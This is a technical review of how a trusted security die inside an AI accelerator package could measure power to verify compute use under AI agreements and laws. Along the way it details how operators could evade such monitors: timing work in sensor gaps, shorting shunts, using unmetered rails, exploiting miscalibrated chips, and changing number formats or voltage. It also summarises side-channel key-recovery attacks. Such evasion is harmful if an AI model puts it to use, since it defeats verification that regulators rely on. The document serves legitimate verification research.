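# Estimating AI compute use from power and activity sensors in an in-package security die

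## What an in-package security die is and what it would be asked to measure

An in-package security die is a small chip, made from a single piece of silicon, that would share a sealed housing (the package) with the main processor of an AI accelerator. Someone other than the accelerator's owner would vouch for it. The idea belongs to AI governance, where governments or inspectors may want to know what a data centre's chips have been doing without relying on the owner's software. The die would take physical measurements beside the processor, mainly of the current flowing into it, and sign them so that an outside party could use them as evidence. No published experiment appears to have placed such a die inside an AI accelerator. The available evidence comes from circuit theory, laboratory measurements on ordinary graphics processors (GPUs), and neighbouring fields such as side-channel research,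 which studies how a chip's power draw or other emissions reveal what it is computing.

### The package and its parts

An AI accelerator such as NVIDIA's H100 is a processor for multiplying large matrices, the operation that dominates the training and use of neural networks. The compute die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The compute die and memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon whose fine wiring carries data between them. Engineers call this arrangement 2.5D integration.

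Data also leaves the package. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put the H100's memory traffic at about 3 terabytes per second. NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between accelerators, carries 900 gigabytes per second, and PCIe, which leads to the broader network, carries 128 gigabytes per second.

Power arrives from the circuit board, and voltage regulators step it down. Separate supply lines called power rails, each at its own voltage, feed the logic, the memory and other parts. The regulators, the wiring and the capacitors that smooth the current form the power delivery network. This network carries a lot of power. NVIDIA's B200, for example, gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip.

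A security die could sit in the power path, between the regulators and the compute die or alongside a rail, and sense current or voltage. It could also sit in the data path and observe traffic. Petrie and Aarne call a component in the data path an interlock. They consider building it as a block within the accelerator's own die, as a chiplet (a small die that works with others in one package), as part of the memory stack, or as a separate relay outside. The closer an interlock is to the compute die, the less room it has and the more bandwidth it must handle. A sensor that only measures power carries no traffic, so it doesn't have to handle that bandwidth.

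The interposer is another candidate. An ordinary one contains only wires, but an active interposer also contains transistors, so it can hold voltage regulators, network routers and monitoring circuits. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) argues that an active interposer is a better place for security functions than a separate chiplet. The paper notes that a security chiplet receives only what the network between the chiplets delivers to it, so a malicious chiplet can act without being observed, and that an untrusted factory may have compromised the security chiplet too. Active interposers use older manufacturing processes, typically 65 or 90 nanometres, so a trusted domestic plant could realistically produce them.

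The monitors check memory permissions in general-purpose processors, using a 64-core design as the example, and take no power readings. That design also moves the voltage regulators into the interposer, which cut the worst voltage loss along the supply wiring by 73.7% compared with a passive interposer. Current passes through these regulators on its way to the compute die, so they would be a natural place for a sensor. This is an inference from a processor design, and nobody has built such an accelerator.

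Any in-package die would be slow to come into wide use, because it can't be added to chips that have already shipped. Petrie and Aarne guess that manufacturers would need one to four years to put such hardware into all leading designs. Older accelerators would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced training. Several of the proposals below therefore focus on devices that inspectors could attach to existing machines.

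### Counting operations and recognising training

An inspector might want to know how many arithmetic operations a chip performed over a day or a month, and whether they were used to train a model or to run one. Training passes data through the model, works out how each weight should change and applies the changes. The last step is called the optimiser update. In a large run, thousands of chips repeat this cycle together and exchange results each time. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, has no optimiser update and needs far less communication between chips.

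The amount of computation and the type of workload have to be measured separately. A cluster serving a popular chatbot may perform more operations in a year than the model's training took without breaking any rule on training. A site with a modest count may be contributing to a training run shared across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) raises this concern and gives 5,000 chips as an example of what one site might contribute.

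Laws use operation counts because training compute has tracked what models can do, and because developers can work it out before training starts. Scher and Thiergart call it only sometimes a proxy for risk. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the duties on such models began to apply in August 2025. California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold and required American developers to report large training runs from 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

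*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives an H100's peak rate as 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁶ operations and under 12 days to reach 10²⁵, though real runs fall short of the peak and take longer. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of enforcement mechanisms for AI agreements, estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip. Dividing the power per chip by the peak rate gives about one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation. The energy per operation varies, and the operator has considerable control over it, so a fixed ratio can't reliably convert power readings into operation counts.

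The legal threshold applies to a model, whose training may occupy thousands of packages for months, so even if each die gave a perfect count, someone would have to add up the readings and attribute them to the right run. The operations counted also differ. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, distinguish the operations that the silicon executes from those that the training algorithm requires. Power reflects the executed operations, including any redundant ones.

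### Who has proposed physical sensing

Shavit's early, detailed plan relied on firmware rather than physical sensors. The firmware on each chip would save a fingerprint of the weights in memory at random moments. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips and demand training records that account for each fingerprint. Sampling would keep the labour manageable. With ten million chips in the world, Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, would take some 232,000 chip inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors. But Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing an unrelated job such as climate modelling, and so accepted that some chips would have to go unmonitored.

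Scher and Thiergart examined this gap assuming that a well-resourced state is cheating. In their scheme, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check it, and the centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Power readings could help classify the work. Scher and Thiergart judged this likely difficult against such an opponent, but perhaps feasible if inspectors got temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled recordings for comparison. They found restricting bandwidth more promising. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another and an outside connection with enough bandwidth for an inference service's text but too little for the data chips exchange during training.

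The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, comes closest to an in-package security die. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure containing an accelerator and a small, open-source "guarantee processor". The processor would observe the accelerator and sign claims about it, for instance that a model's training stayed under a certain number of operations, without disclosing the actual figure. Guarantee processors on many devices would pool their claims, which is one way to add up compute use across packages. In the companion technical report, Petrie and Aarne allow the guarantee processor to be a standalone chiplet. Power is a secondary measurement in that report, used to cross-check memory contents, instructions, network traffic and performance counters because it is difficult to falsify without physical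 changes to the hardware.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a more demanding use of sensors. Analog sensors, such as power meters, form one of their six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. The operator declares its workloads, and secure computers check the declarations, for example by reproducing the results. The meters provide an independent estimate of total compute, which the declared workloads must add up to. The sensors sit outside the chip so that inspectors could retrofit them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues list designing suitable sensors and modelling a workload's expected power signature as unsolved problems, and they expect operators to be able to evade this layer until research on such problems has advanced substantially.

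In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya rejects the aim of measuring total training operations and the split between training and inference. Cankaya argues that these measures are too coarse to police the rules that matter, such as a requirement that models keep a readable chain of reasoning or a ban on certain uses. Cankaya would instead tap the network connections, record a cryptographic fingerprint of everything that crosses them and re-run random samples. The design's analog sensors are there to detect radio or acoustic signals leaking out of a monitored facility. The objection seems right for rules about content, since no power reading will show what a model was used for. It is weaker where the law already states its limit in operations. Cankaya's design also keeps "resource accounting",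 which compares how busy the hardware was with what it produced, to guard against hidden work.

Cankaya's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that both sides would have to trust the die. A security die in a rival state's accelerators would have to satisfy the verifier that its readings have not been falsified and the owner that it leaks no secrets. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and by Cankaya's account they have produced only extremely simple circuits. Attackers can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical doping of its transistors, which leaves no added parts or layout changes for a microscope to find. Any estimate of what a security die could measure assumes that both sides trust it.

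### The threat model

The operator runs the chips and may want to hide some of the work, while the verifier checks the operator's claims and does not trust the operator's software. Declared work is the computation that the operator admits to, and covert work is whatever else runs on the same chips. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator controls the software, data values, number formats, clocks, scheduling and idle states, but cannot forge or alter the sensor's readings. The operator can still change what the sensor measures, for example by doing covert arithmetic in a number format that uses less energy. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the declared work really ran, which a power reading cannot establish and other methods would have to check.

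Shavit and Cankaya also assume that the operator is a "covert adversary", which cheats only if it expects to go unnoticed. The sensor therefore doesn't have to survive an open attack, because a broken sensor or a refused inspection is itself a warning. Accordingly, Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough for verification, while enforcing limits on future use would need one that disables the chip.

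The assumption that the operator cannot alter the sensor is still a strong one. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat today's best enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. A die inside the package has some advantage because rerouting current around it would presumably require opening the package, whereas a probe on the board has exposed wiring unless an enclosure covers the whole board.

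### Four places for a sensor

A chip's electrical activity can be measured at several points between its transistors and the grid. These points differ in who controls them and how much other equipment the reading includes. NVIDIA's GPUs already report their own power, clock speed and memory use through a software interface called NVML. Kimpson and colleagues object that such counters are on silicon the operator controls, and that making them trustworthy would require tamper-resistant read paths and verified monitoring firmware that do not yet exist.

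Researchers can clip instruments onto the accelerator's power supply on the board. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is an example of this approach. It cites a set of current recordings from an NVIDIA H200 that covers training, inference and non-AI jobs, including some recordings in which training was hidden inside declared inference.

*How to Catch a GPU* finds that a utility can see a facility's 10-megawatt load, but that the load looks like other industrial loads of that size and an operator can hide it by generating its own power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a passive meter on a whole facility can detect synchronous training inside a declared inference workload. These findings are compatible because the meter is used at a site already known to run AI, where there is a declaration to test, while a utility looking for unknown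 sites has only the size of the load.

| Position | What it reads | Main weakness against the operator | Built so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own counters | Power, clocks and memory use, as the chip reports them | The operator controls the silicon and software | Standard on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs |
| In-package security die | Current or voltage on single rails, or traffic on links | Trust in its manufacture and in the enclosure | Nothing published for an AI accelerator; Williams and colleagues review monitoring interposers for general processors |
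| Board probe | Current into the accelerator | Exposed wiring, unless an enclosure covers the board | H200 recordings; a flexHEG prototype that measures power externally, which Petrie and Aarne mention |
| Facility meter | Combined draw of many machines | Other loads and off-grid generation | Utility metering; the detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* |

The empty cell in the second row means that nearly all the measurements relevant to a security die come from other positions, so applying them to the die is an inference. A die with access to individual rails should provide at least as much information as a board probe if its sensor is as good, but that sensor would have to fit on a small piece of silicon next to a processor giving off a kilowatt of heat.

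## What a sensor inside the package could read, and how accurately

Power is voltage multiplied by current. An analogue-to-digital converter can measure voltage directly, but the instrument must first convert current into a voltage. A security die could do this by putting a small resistance in the current's path, or it could infer the current from how far the voltage on a shared supply line drops when the compute die works hard. It could also read the compute die's clock, voltage and temperature, which would help a verifier interpret the power measurement.

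### Measuring the current in a supply line

A shunt resistor is the usual tool for measuring current. It has a small, known resistance and carries the whole current, so the voltage across it is the current multiplied by the resistance (Ohm's law). In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) found shunts on the circuit boards of NVIDIA GPUs from the Kepler generation onwards, apart from some cheaper cards. On the RTX 2060 Super, a consumer card, current flows from the power connector through 5-milliohm shunts to the voltage regulators, and from there to the GPU die.

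Yang and colleagues checked the GPUs' own readings with an external meter that works the same way. It has a 1-milliohm shunt and a converter that divides a 200-amp range into steps of about 0.05 amps, or about 0.6 watts on a 12-volt line. The meter takes 34,000 samples a second internally, but the link to the recording computer reduced this to 5,000.

This circuit would not work unchanged inside the package. A 700-watt accelerator on a 12-volt line draws about 58 amps, and a 5-milliohm shunt on that line loses about 17 watts as heat. After the regulators, the logic runs at roughly one volt, so the same 700 watts takes 700 amps, and even a 1-milliohm shunt would lose 490 watts. Keeping the loss to about 5 watts would require a 10-microohm shunt. It would produce 7 millivolts at full load, and a 1% change in current would move that by 70 microvolts. The security die would have to detect that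 change beside a processor that switches hundreds of amps. A designer could use the resistance of the package's existing wiring instead of adding a shunt, but would then have to measure that resistance in every package.

Voltage regulators inside the package would ease the problem. The package could then take in power at a higher voltage, and doubling the voltage halves the current and cuts the heat in a given shunt to a quarter. Many regulators also measure their output current in order to control it, so a security die that contained the regulators could report that measurement. Most accelerators have their main regulators outside the package. NVIDIA's H100, for example, has them on the surrounding circuit board. Intel's Data Center GPU Max, code-named Ponte Vecchio, is an exception, with regulators built into the silicon beneath its compute dies. Those regulators are part of Intel's design,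 so a verifier would have to trust Intel or replace them.

Overclockers have short-circuited a card's shunt resistor so that the card under-reads its current and keeps running past its power limit. An operator could hide power from a verifier's board sensor in the same way. If the sensor is inside the sealed package, it might be easier to draw power through a supply line that the sensor doesn't cover than to tamper with the sensor. The external meter that Yang and colleagues used missed the 3.3-volt line, which can carry up to 10 watts. A security die would need a sensor on every supply line that can power the arithmetic circuits.

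### Measuring voltage drops on a shared supply

A security die that shares a supply with the compute die could do without a shunt. The wiring between the regulator and the dies has some resistance R and inductance L, so the voltage at the dies is

V = V_reg − I·R − L·(dI/dt)

where V_reg is the regulator's output voltage, I is the current and dI/dt is how fast the current changes. Heavy work lowers V. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so the security die can use the speed of its own logic as a voltmeter. Researchers developed most of these sensors on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, because they could test a sensor there without making a new chip.

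A ring oscillator is a loop containing an odd number of inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The signal never settles, and a counter records how many cycles it completes in a fixed period. *SHIELD* (2023), which proposes a defence against power snooping on shared FPGAs, relates the oscillator's frequency to the voltage at its location through two constants that have to be found by calibration. A 500-megahertz oscillator completes 500 cycles in a microsecond, so a count that long can't register a frequency change smaller than 0.2%. Counting for a millisecond makes the resolution a thousand times finer but averages out faster changes.

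A time-to-digital converter is quicker and can produce a new reading at every clock tick. It sends a signal edge down a chain of delay elements and records how far the edge has travelled by the next tick. The edge travels less far when the voltage is low. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) uses these converters because ring oscillators use a lot of power and perform poorly where a measurement needs picosecond precision. The converters need calibration too. Before using one, an engineer has to adjust its delays so that tiny voltage changes alter the output.

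Both circuits measure voltage, which the operator can control to a considerable degree. Accelerators change their voltage and clock speed as they run (dynamic voltage and frequency scaling, or DVFS), so software can move the logic rail by a hundred millivolts or more, while the drop across the supply wiring may be only tens of millivolts. A single sensor could not distinguish a lower regulator setting from a heavier load. Two sensors at different points along the supply would help, because the difference between their readings depends on the current and not on the regulator's setting. This arrangement uses the wiring as a shunt, so it needs the same package-by-package calibration. The operator could also run filler work to obscure the signal.

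### Reading the clock, voltage and temperature

An operation uses more energy at a higher voltage, and the voltage usually rises with the clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a power meter outside the chip measures neither voltage nor clock speed, and that knowing both would reduce the amount of work an operator could hide. A die inside the package might provide both values.

Voltage is the simplest of the three to measure. A thin wire from the rail to a converter on the security die carries almost no current, so it causes almost no loss. The operator can't alter the reading without altering the rail's voltage.

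Modern chips already contain the sensors for the other two. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Distributing Intelligence Inside Multi-Die Assemblies*, Letizia Giuliano of Alphawave Semi, which designs chip interfaces, describes a network of process, voltage and temperature monitors spread across a chip. Engineers read them through the chip's registers while it runs. In an accelerator, however, these monitors would sit on the compute die, and the operator's software or firmware could intercept the readings before they reach the security die. A dedicated wire carrying the clock signal would avoid the software, but the verifier would still depend on the compute die's designer to connect it to the real clock.

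A security die might be able to find the compute die's clock speed without the compute die's help. Logic draws a pulse of current at each clock tick, which causes a ripple in the supply voltage at the clock's frequency. But designers add capacitors partly to suppress this ripple, and no one appears to have published a test that recovers an AI accelerator's clock speed from it.

Temperature changes more slowly than power because silicon and coolers store heat. A thermometer on the security die would also pick up heat from the memory stacks, and its readings would depend on the cooling, which the operator controls. The thermometer would mainly be useful for correcting the other sensors.

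Chip designers have begun to consider putting monitors on separate dies. *Security Helper Chiplets* (Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh, 2025) proposes moving hardware security monitoring to its own chiplet, because monitoring competes for area and power on the main chip. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, filed a patent application in August 2023 (US 2025/0079342 A1) for a package that mixes chiplets from trusted and untrusted suppliers. According to PatSnap's automated outline of the application, *System architecture, block diagrams, encryption datapath, flowchart*, the figures show monitors for cache misses, memory accesses, power and temperature.

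The application claims a system that monitors the trusted chiplet's own state, which can include a rise in power, and treats an anomaly there as a sign that an untrusted neighbouring chiplet is misbehaving. The system then takes a protective step, such as cutting off the neighbour's access to shared memory, and learns from the result. None of the claims covers measuring how much work the untrusted chiplet does. Prosecution Insights' *Secured Crypto Processor for Chiplet Security Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a decision of 27 February 2026 in which the US patent examiner rejected the main claims as obvious.

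### Experiments in which one chip sensed another

Security researchers have repeatedly used one circuit to read the activity of another on the same power supply. *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (2020), a survey, describes an attack that used 20 ring-oscillator sensors to recover a private key for RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. The attack needed an average of nine encrypted messages, even though a strip of unused logic separated the sensors from the encryption circuit. It also worked when the encryption ran on an ordinary processor that shared a power network with the FPGA. Other attacks succeeded with the sensor on one FPGA and the target on another. According to *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020), also a survey, these cross-chip attacks require both chips to be on the same board and draw on the same power supply.

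Large FPGAs are a closer match to a security die beside a compute die, because they often consist of several dies on one interposer in a single package. In *Reading Between the Dies*, Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer built covert channels between these dies, showing that the physical separation does not isolate two users of one FPGA. In a covert channel, one circuit sends a message by deliberately changing something that another circuit can measure. This is easier than a verifier's task, because the sender is designed to help the receiver and can use a strong, regular signal.

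*Cross-board Power-Based FPGA, CPU, and GPU Covert Channels*, by the same team (Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer), showed that an FPGA could receive signals from another FPGA, a CPU and a GPU on separate boards that shared only a power supply unit. The GPU result matters most here because an accelerator is the same kind of chip. The sensor was outside the GPU's package and board, whereas a security die would be much closer to its target, so its signal would probably be stronger.

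*ChipletQuake* used the closest physical arrangement to a security die, but to detect hardware tampering rather than estimate compute use. Monfared and colleagues placed 32 monitoring blocks on one die of a multi-die FPGA made by AMD's Xilinx division. Each block pairs a time-to-digital converter with a chain of inverters that can draw current at a chosen frequency. The inverters disturb the shared supply, and the converters record the voltage response, which reveals the supply's impedance (its opposition to current at each frequency). A physical change to a neighbouring die or to the interposer alters the impedance, so the monitoring die can detect the change by comparing each measurement with one from a device known to be good. Monfared and colleagues report detecting both hardware Trojans (malicious circuits hidden in a chip) and tampering with the interposer, even when the added circuits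 were passive.

The active method disturbs the supply because earlier sensors, which only recorded the neighbour's activity, gave noisy and imprecise readings that researchers needed machine learning to classify with acceptable accuracy. This is evidence against using a simple voltage sensor to count operations. A verifier could still use the active method to check that nobody has rerouted the compute die's current or added components around the sensor. Each check uses randomly chosen blocks and frequencies, so an operator could not replay an old answer.

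A sensor may not need to touch the power supply to read its current. In *Spying Across Chiplets*, Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026) simulated a communication chiplet that uses an antenna or similar structure to pick up the supply current of a chiplet facing it. They simulated a small encryption circuit in an old 130-nanometre process and recorded its supply current for all 256 possible inputs. They fed these currents into an electromagnetic model of a supply line 1 millimetre long, running 20 micrometres from a probe on the other chiplet. The probe was either a metal plate 50 micrometres square or a wire as long as the supply line. The simulated signal from either probe was enough to recover the 8-bit key, though with the wire only the last part of the recording was useful.

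The plate responds to changes in current, so its output resembles the rate of change of the original signal. Di Natale and colleagues rebuilt the waveform by adding up the samples, which leaves an unknown constant. This constant hardly matters to an attacker trying to extract a key, but a verifier needs it because it is the steady power, on which the total energy over a month depends. A contactless sensor could therefore show the timing of the work, but another instrument would be needed to measure how much power it took.

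The simulation also omitted decoupling capacitors, which hold the supply voltage steady, and simplified the wiring layout. Di Natale and colleagues conclude only that some leakage is possible, and urge caution about its strength.

These experiments were designed to detect keys, messages or tampering. None was designed to measure a neighbouring die's power in watts, which a verifier would need to estimate operations. It is also uncertain whether the results would apply to AI accelerators. An accelerator draws far more current than the small circuits in these tests, which should strengthen the signal, but it also has much more capacitance to smooth the supply. Monfared and colleagues note that the interposer in AMD's FPGAs gives each die its own power connections, partly to reduce interference between dies. A sensor in such a package would detect a weaker signal unless the designer deliberately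 connected the security die to the power rail it was meant to monitor.

### How accurate the built-in GPU sensors are

NVIDIA's own sensors are the most widely tested power sensors on accelerators. They measure power on the board, and the chip's software reports the readings. Yang and colleagues tested over 70 GPUs, including ten A100s and ten H100s. Their test program alternated between heavy arithmetic and sleep, so the true power followed a square wave with known timing. For the cards they had physical access to, they also compared the reported power with readings from an external meter.

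The sensors updated slowly, and on some models each reading covered only part of the time since the previous one.

| GPU and type of reading | New value every | Time averaged in each value | Share of time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms | 50% |
| Turing generation | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100% |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| H100, "instant" | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| H100, "average" | 100 ms | 1 second | 100%, if the average is continuous |

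Yang and colleagues ran a 325-millisecond program four times on an A100 and got power readings from 80 to 200 watts. With a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the standard deviation of the energy error reached 30%. Adding 25-millisecond pauses between repetitions shifted the work relative to the sensor's window and reduced the standard deviation to below 5%. The H100's one-second average may avoid this timing problem, but Yang and colleagues checked one-second averages against a meter on a different card, the RTX 3090.

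*PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an open-source measuring tool, also puts the update rate of NVIDIA's sensors at about 10 readings a second. It reports that researchers have had to make short programs run several orders of magnitude longer to collect enough samples. Other researchers have sampled AMD's MI250X every 10 milliseconds but did not establish whether faster sampling is possible.

An operator could hide heavy work from the A100's sensor by running it during the 75 milliseconds that the sensor skips in each cycle. The cycle starts when the machine boots, and users can't set it or synchronise with it. An operator could presumably still work out the timing by running short bursts and noting which ones registered. A security die should therefore measure continuously or, if it has to sample, do so at random times that the operator can't predict.

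The error was also larger than the ±5 watts in NVIDIA's documentation. Yang and colleagues found that it grows with the load and is mostly within ±5%, which is 35 watts on a 700-watt H100. They attribute it to the tolerance of the shunt resistors. Some of the difference may come from their own meter, which is rated accurate to ±0.5 amps. That is 4% of a 12.5-amp reading, but only about 1.4% of the 35 amps that an RTX 3090 draws near its limit.

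The errors were consistent on any one card. On an RTX 3090 tested at seven levels of load, the reported and measured power lay almost exactly on a straight line, but the slope was wrong. A verifier could correct the sensor by comparing its readings with measured power at idle and at full load. The slope varied from card to card without a clear pattern by model or manufacturer, so each card would need its own correction. If ordinary board sensors are accurate to within 5% without this correction, a well-calibrated shunt sensor serving a security die could plausibly do better. This is an inference from the board to the package, where the available signal would be much smaller.

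### What degrades a reading

Decoupling capacitors limit how quickly a sensor can track power more than they distort its energy measurements. They supply current during a short burst of work and recharge afterwards, so a shunt ahead of them measures a smoothed version of the compute die's demand. The charge still passes through the shunt, so a long average remains correct. According to Monfared and colleagues, the regulator and board components dominate the supply's behaviour at low frequencies, while the interposer and dies dominate at high ones. A die in the package could therefore follow faster events than a probe on the board. Whether that speed is useful depends on the frequencies at which AI workloads differ, which the laboratory classifier studies described below have examined.

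Temperature affects every method. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so if the sensor uses the package's own wiring as its shunt, warming by 20 degrees shifts the reading by about 8%. That is more than the error Yang and colleagues found in the GPU boards. Shunts made of special alloys vary far less but take up space. Temperature also changes the speed of ring oscillators and delay chains. An operator who controls the fans or coolant could use these effects to lower the readings, so the security die would need its own thermometer close to the sensing element.

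Chips from the same production line differ as well. Two ring oscillators of the same design run at different frequencies, and two nominally equal shunts have different resistances. Yang and colleagues warn that these errors are not guaranteed to cancel across a large site. If 10,000 sensors had independent errors of 5%, the error in their total would be only about 0.05%. But an operator could attach its own meters, find the accelerators whose sensors under-read, and run the covert work on those. Calibrating each die before it leaves the factory would remove most of this opportunity.

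Ageing then undoes some of the calibration. Transistors slow over years of use, especially when hot, so a ring oscillator's reading gradually falls below the true voltage. To deal with this, designers often keep a second oscillator switched off except for brief comparisons, so that it ages less. The shunt and its connections can drift too, and neither is easy to recheck once the package is sealed.

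The operator could cheat when the verifier recalibrates the sensor in the field. If the verifier asks for a standard test program and adjusts the sensor to match the program's expected power, the operator could run extra work alongside the test, and the sensor would read too low from then on. A security die could avoid this by drawing a known current itself and measuring how far the voltage moves. The inverter chains in *ChipletQuake* disturb the supply in a similar way. The security die's current would be tiny beside the compute die's 700 amps, so the die would have to repeat the test many times in a pattern the operator can't predict and average the results. Nobody appears to have tried this on an accelerator.

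Shared rails make it harder to attribute power to arithmetic. NVIDIA's built-in reading covers the entire board, including memory and regulator losses. A sensor on the logic rail alone would leave out most of the memory power and regulator losses. A voltage sensor on a shared supply would pick up activity from the memory stacks, any other dies on that supply, and the security die itself.

Random noise is the least serious of these problems. Kimpson and colleagues argue that noise averages away as the verifier watches for longer, provided it is unbiased and uncorrelated over long periods, so they assume a perfect meter. Even with a perfect meter, the verifier would know the energy exactly but would still have to work out how many operations it powered. Errors in the sensor's scale do not average away, so in a real security die they would add to that uncertainty.

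## Why energy alone does not fix the number of operations

The operator can change how much energy each operation takes, and so could do covert work without changing the energy reading. Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much by simplifying the standard formula for a digital chip's power to a linear relation between power and the rate of arithmetic. They considered a meter outside the accelerator, but the mathematics does not depend on where the meter sits, so the result should also apply to a security die that measures only power.

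### From switching transistors to energy per operation

A chip's transistors and wires hold a little electric charge, and changing a bit from 0 to 1 or back moves that charge. This switching accounts for most of a busy chip's power. The rest is static power, which the chip draws even when it does nothing, largely because current leaks through transistors that are nominally off. Together they give

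P = αCV²f + P_static

where P is the chip's total power, C is the total capacitance of its logic (a measure of how much charge it holds), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The activity factor α is the fraction of C that switches in each clock cycle. The formula leaves out short-circuit current, which flows for an instant while a logic gate changes state. *Design for Low Power*, a set of university lecture slides, puts this at under 10% of switching power in a well-matched circuit. It flows only when gates switch, so Kimpson and colleagues treat it as part of C.

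If the chip completes N operations per clock cycle, its operation rate F is N times f. Replacing f with F/N gives

P = rF + P_0, where r = αCV²/N

Here r is the energy per operation and P_0 is the overhead power, which covers leakage, idle memory, cooling and communication. The clock frequency does not appear in r because, at a fixed voltage, doubling the clock doubles both the switching power and the operations per second, so the energy per operation stays the same. The clock still matters indirectly, because chips raise their voltage to run faster. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026) fits power curves to five molecular-dynamics workloads on an H100 and finds that power grows faster than performance above a threshold clock speed.

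The energy per operation, r, is the energy that one more operation uses, which differs from total power divided by the operation rate. Suppose r is 2 picojoules (pJ) and the overhead is 100 watts. At 100 trillion operations a second, the chip draws 300 watts, an average of 3 pJ per operation. At 50 trillion, it draws 200 watts, an average of 4 pJ. An extra operation uses 2 pJ in both cases, so a verifier who divided spare energy by the average would underestimate how many covert operations it could power.

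The overhead isn't a constant either. *EnergAIzer* (2026), a tool for predicting GPU power, treats leakage and board power as an idle draw that hardly depends on the workload and that an engineer can measure directly. *DEFT* (2026), a system for scheduling work across GPUs, adds an idle term that changes with the clock. Either model may be suitable if the operator is honest. Kimpson and colleagues allow a range for the overhead instead of subtracting a known value, because the operator controls the fans, clocks and idle states and could hide work in the gap between the assumed and actual overhead.

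### What the operator can change

Kimpson and colleagues split r into four factors, each of which corresponds to something a verifier might try to check:

r ≈ κ · α · C_eff · V²

The factor κ depends on the number format. An eight-bit multiplication uses smaller circuits than a sixteen-bit one, so it switches less capacitance and the chip can do more of them per clock cycle. NVIDIA's published peak for the A100 is 312 trillion operations a second in sixteen-bit floating point and 624 trillion in eight-bit integers.

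The activity factor α depends on the data. A multiplier that receives the same numbers repeatedly switches few bits. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) multiplied large matrices on an A100 and read its power from the chip's own counters. The chip drew about 239 watts when every entry in a matrix was the same and 398 watts when the entries were random, yet it ran about 4% slower with the random ones. It drew as much power for matrices that were half zeros as for fully random ones if the zeros were scattered evenly, because the energy depends mostly on how much the numbers change from one operation to the next. The difference in power doesn't always show up in the running time. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes experiments by Gregersen and colleagues in which the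 data changed an A100's power by nearly 40% while the running time for a given format stayed almost identical.

The effective capacitance C_eff depends largely on where the data is stored. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 0.15 pJ for a sixteen-bit operation and about 5 pJ for reading one bit from external memory. Fetching a sixteen-bit number would then take about 80 pJ, over 500 times as much as the arithmetic. Large matrix multiplications use each number many times, which spreads this energy over many operations. Multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices takes about 17 billion operations, so reading both from memory once adds about 0.04 pJ per operation. Multiplying a matrix by a single vector uses each matrix entry once, for one multiplication and one addition, so reading the matrix from memory adds about 40 pJ per operation.

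Energy per operation scales with the square of the supply voltage. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that an accelerator can vary its supply voltage by about 10% either side of one volt, which changes the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. The four factors multiply, so if each could vary by a factor of only 1.5, r could vary by a factor of about five.

A security die that measured the supply voltage would determine the last factor. Separate readings of the logic and memory rails would presumably help estimate how much data came from memory. Neither measurement would reveal the number format or the data values.

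### One reading, many workloads

A chip that draws 300 watts above its overhead could be performing 150 trillion operations a second at 2 pJ each, or 300 trillion at 1 pJ each. Over 50 days, 10,000 such chips would perform about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations at 2 pJ each, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ at 1 pJ each. The energy readings would be identical, but only the second total exceeds the European Union's 10²⁵ threshold.

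The formula gives one power reading for any given operation rate, energy per operation and overhead, but many combinations of the three can produce the same reading. A verifier can therefore recover at most a range, from the fewest operations that could explain the reading to the most.

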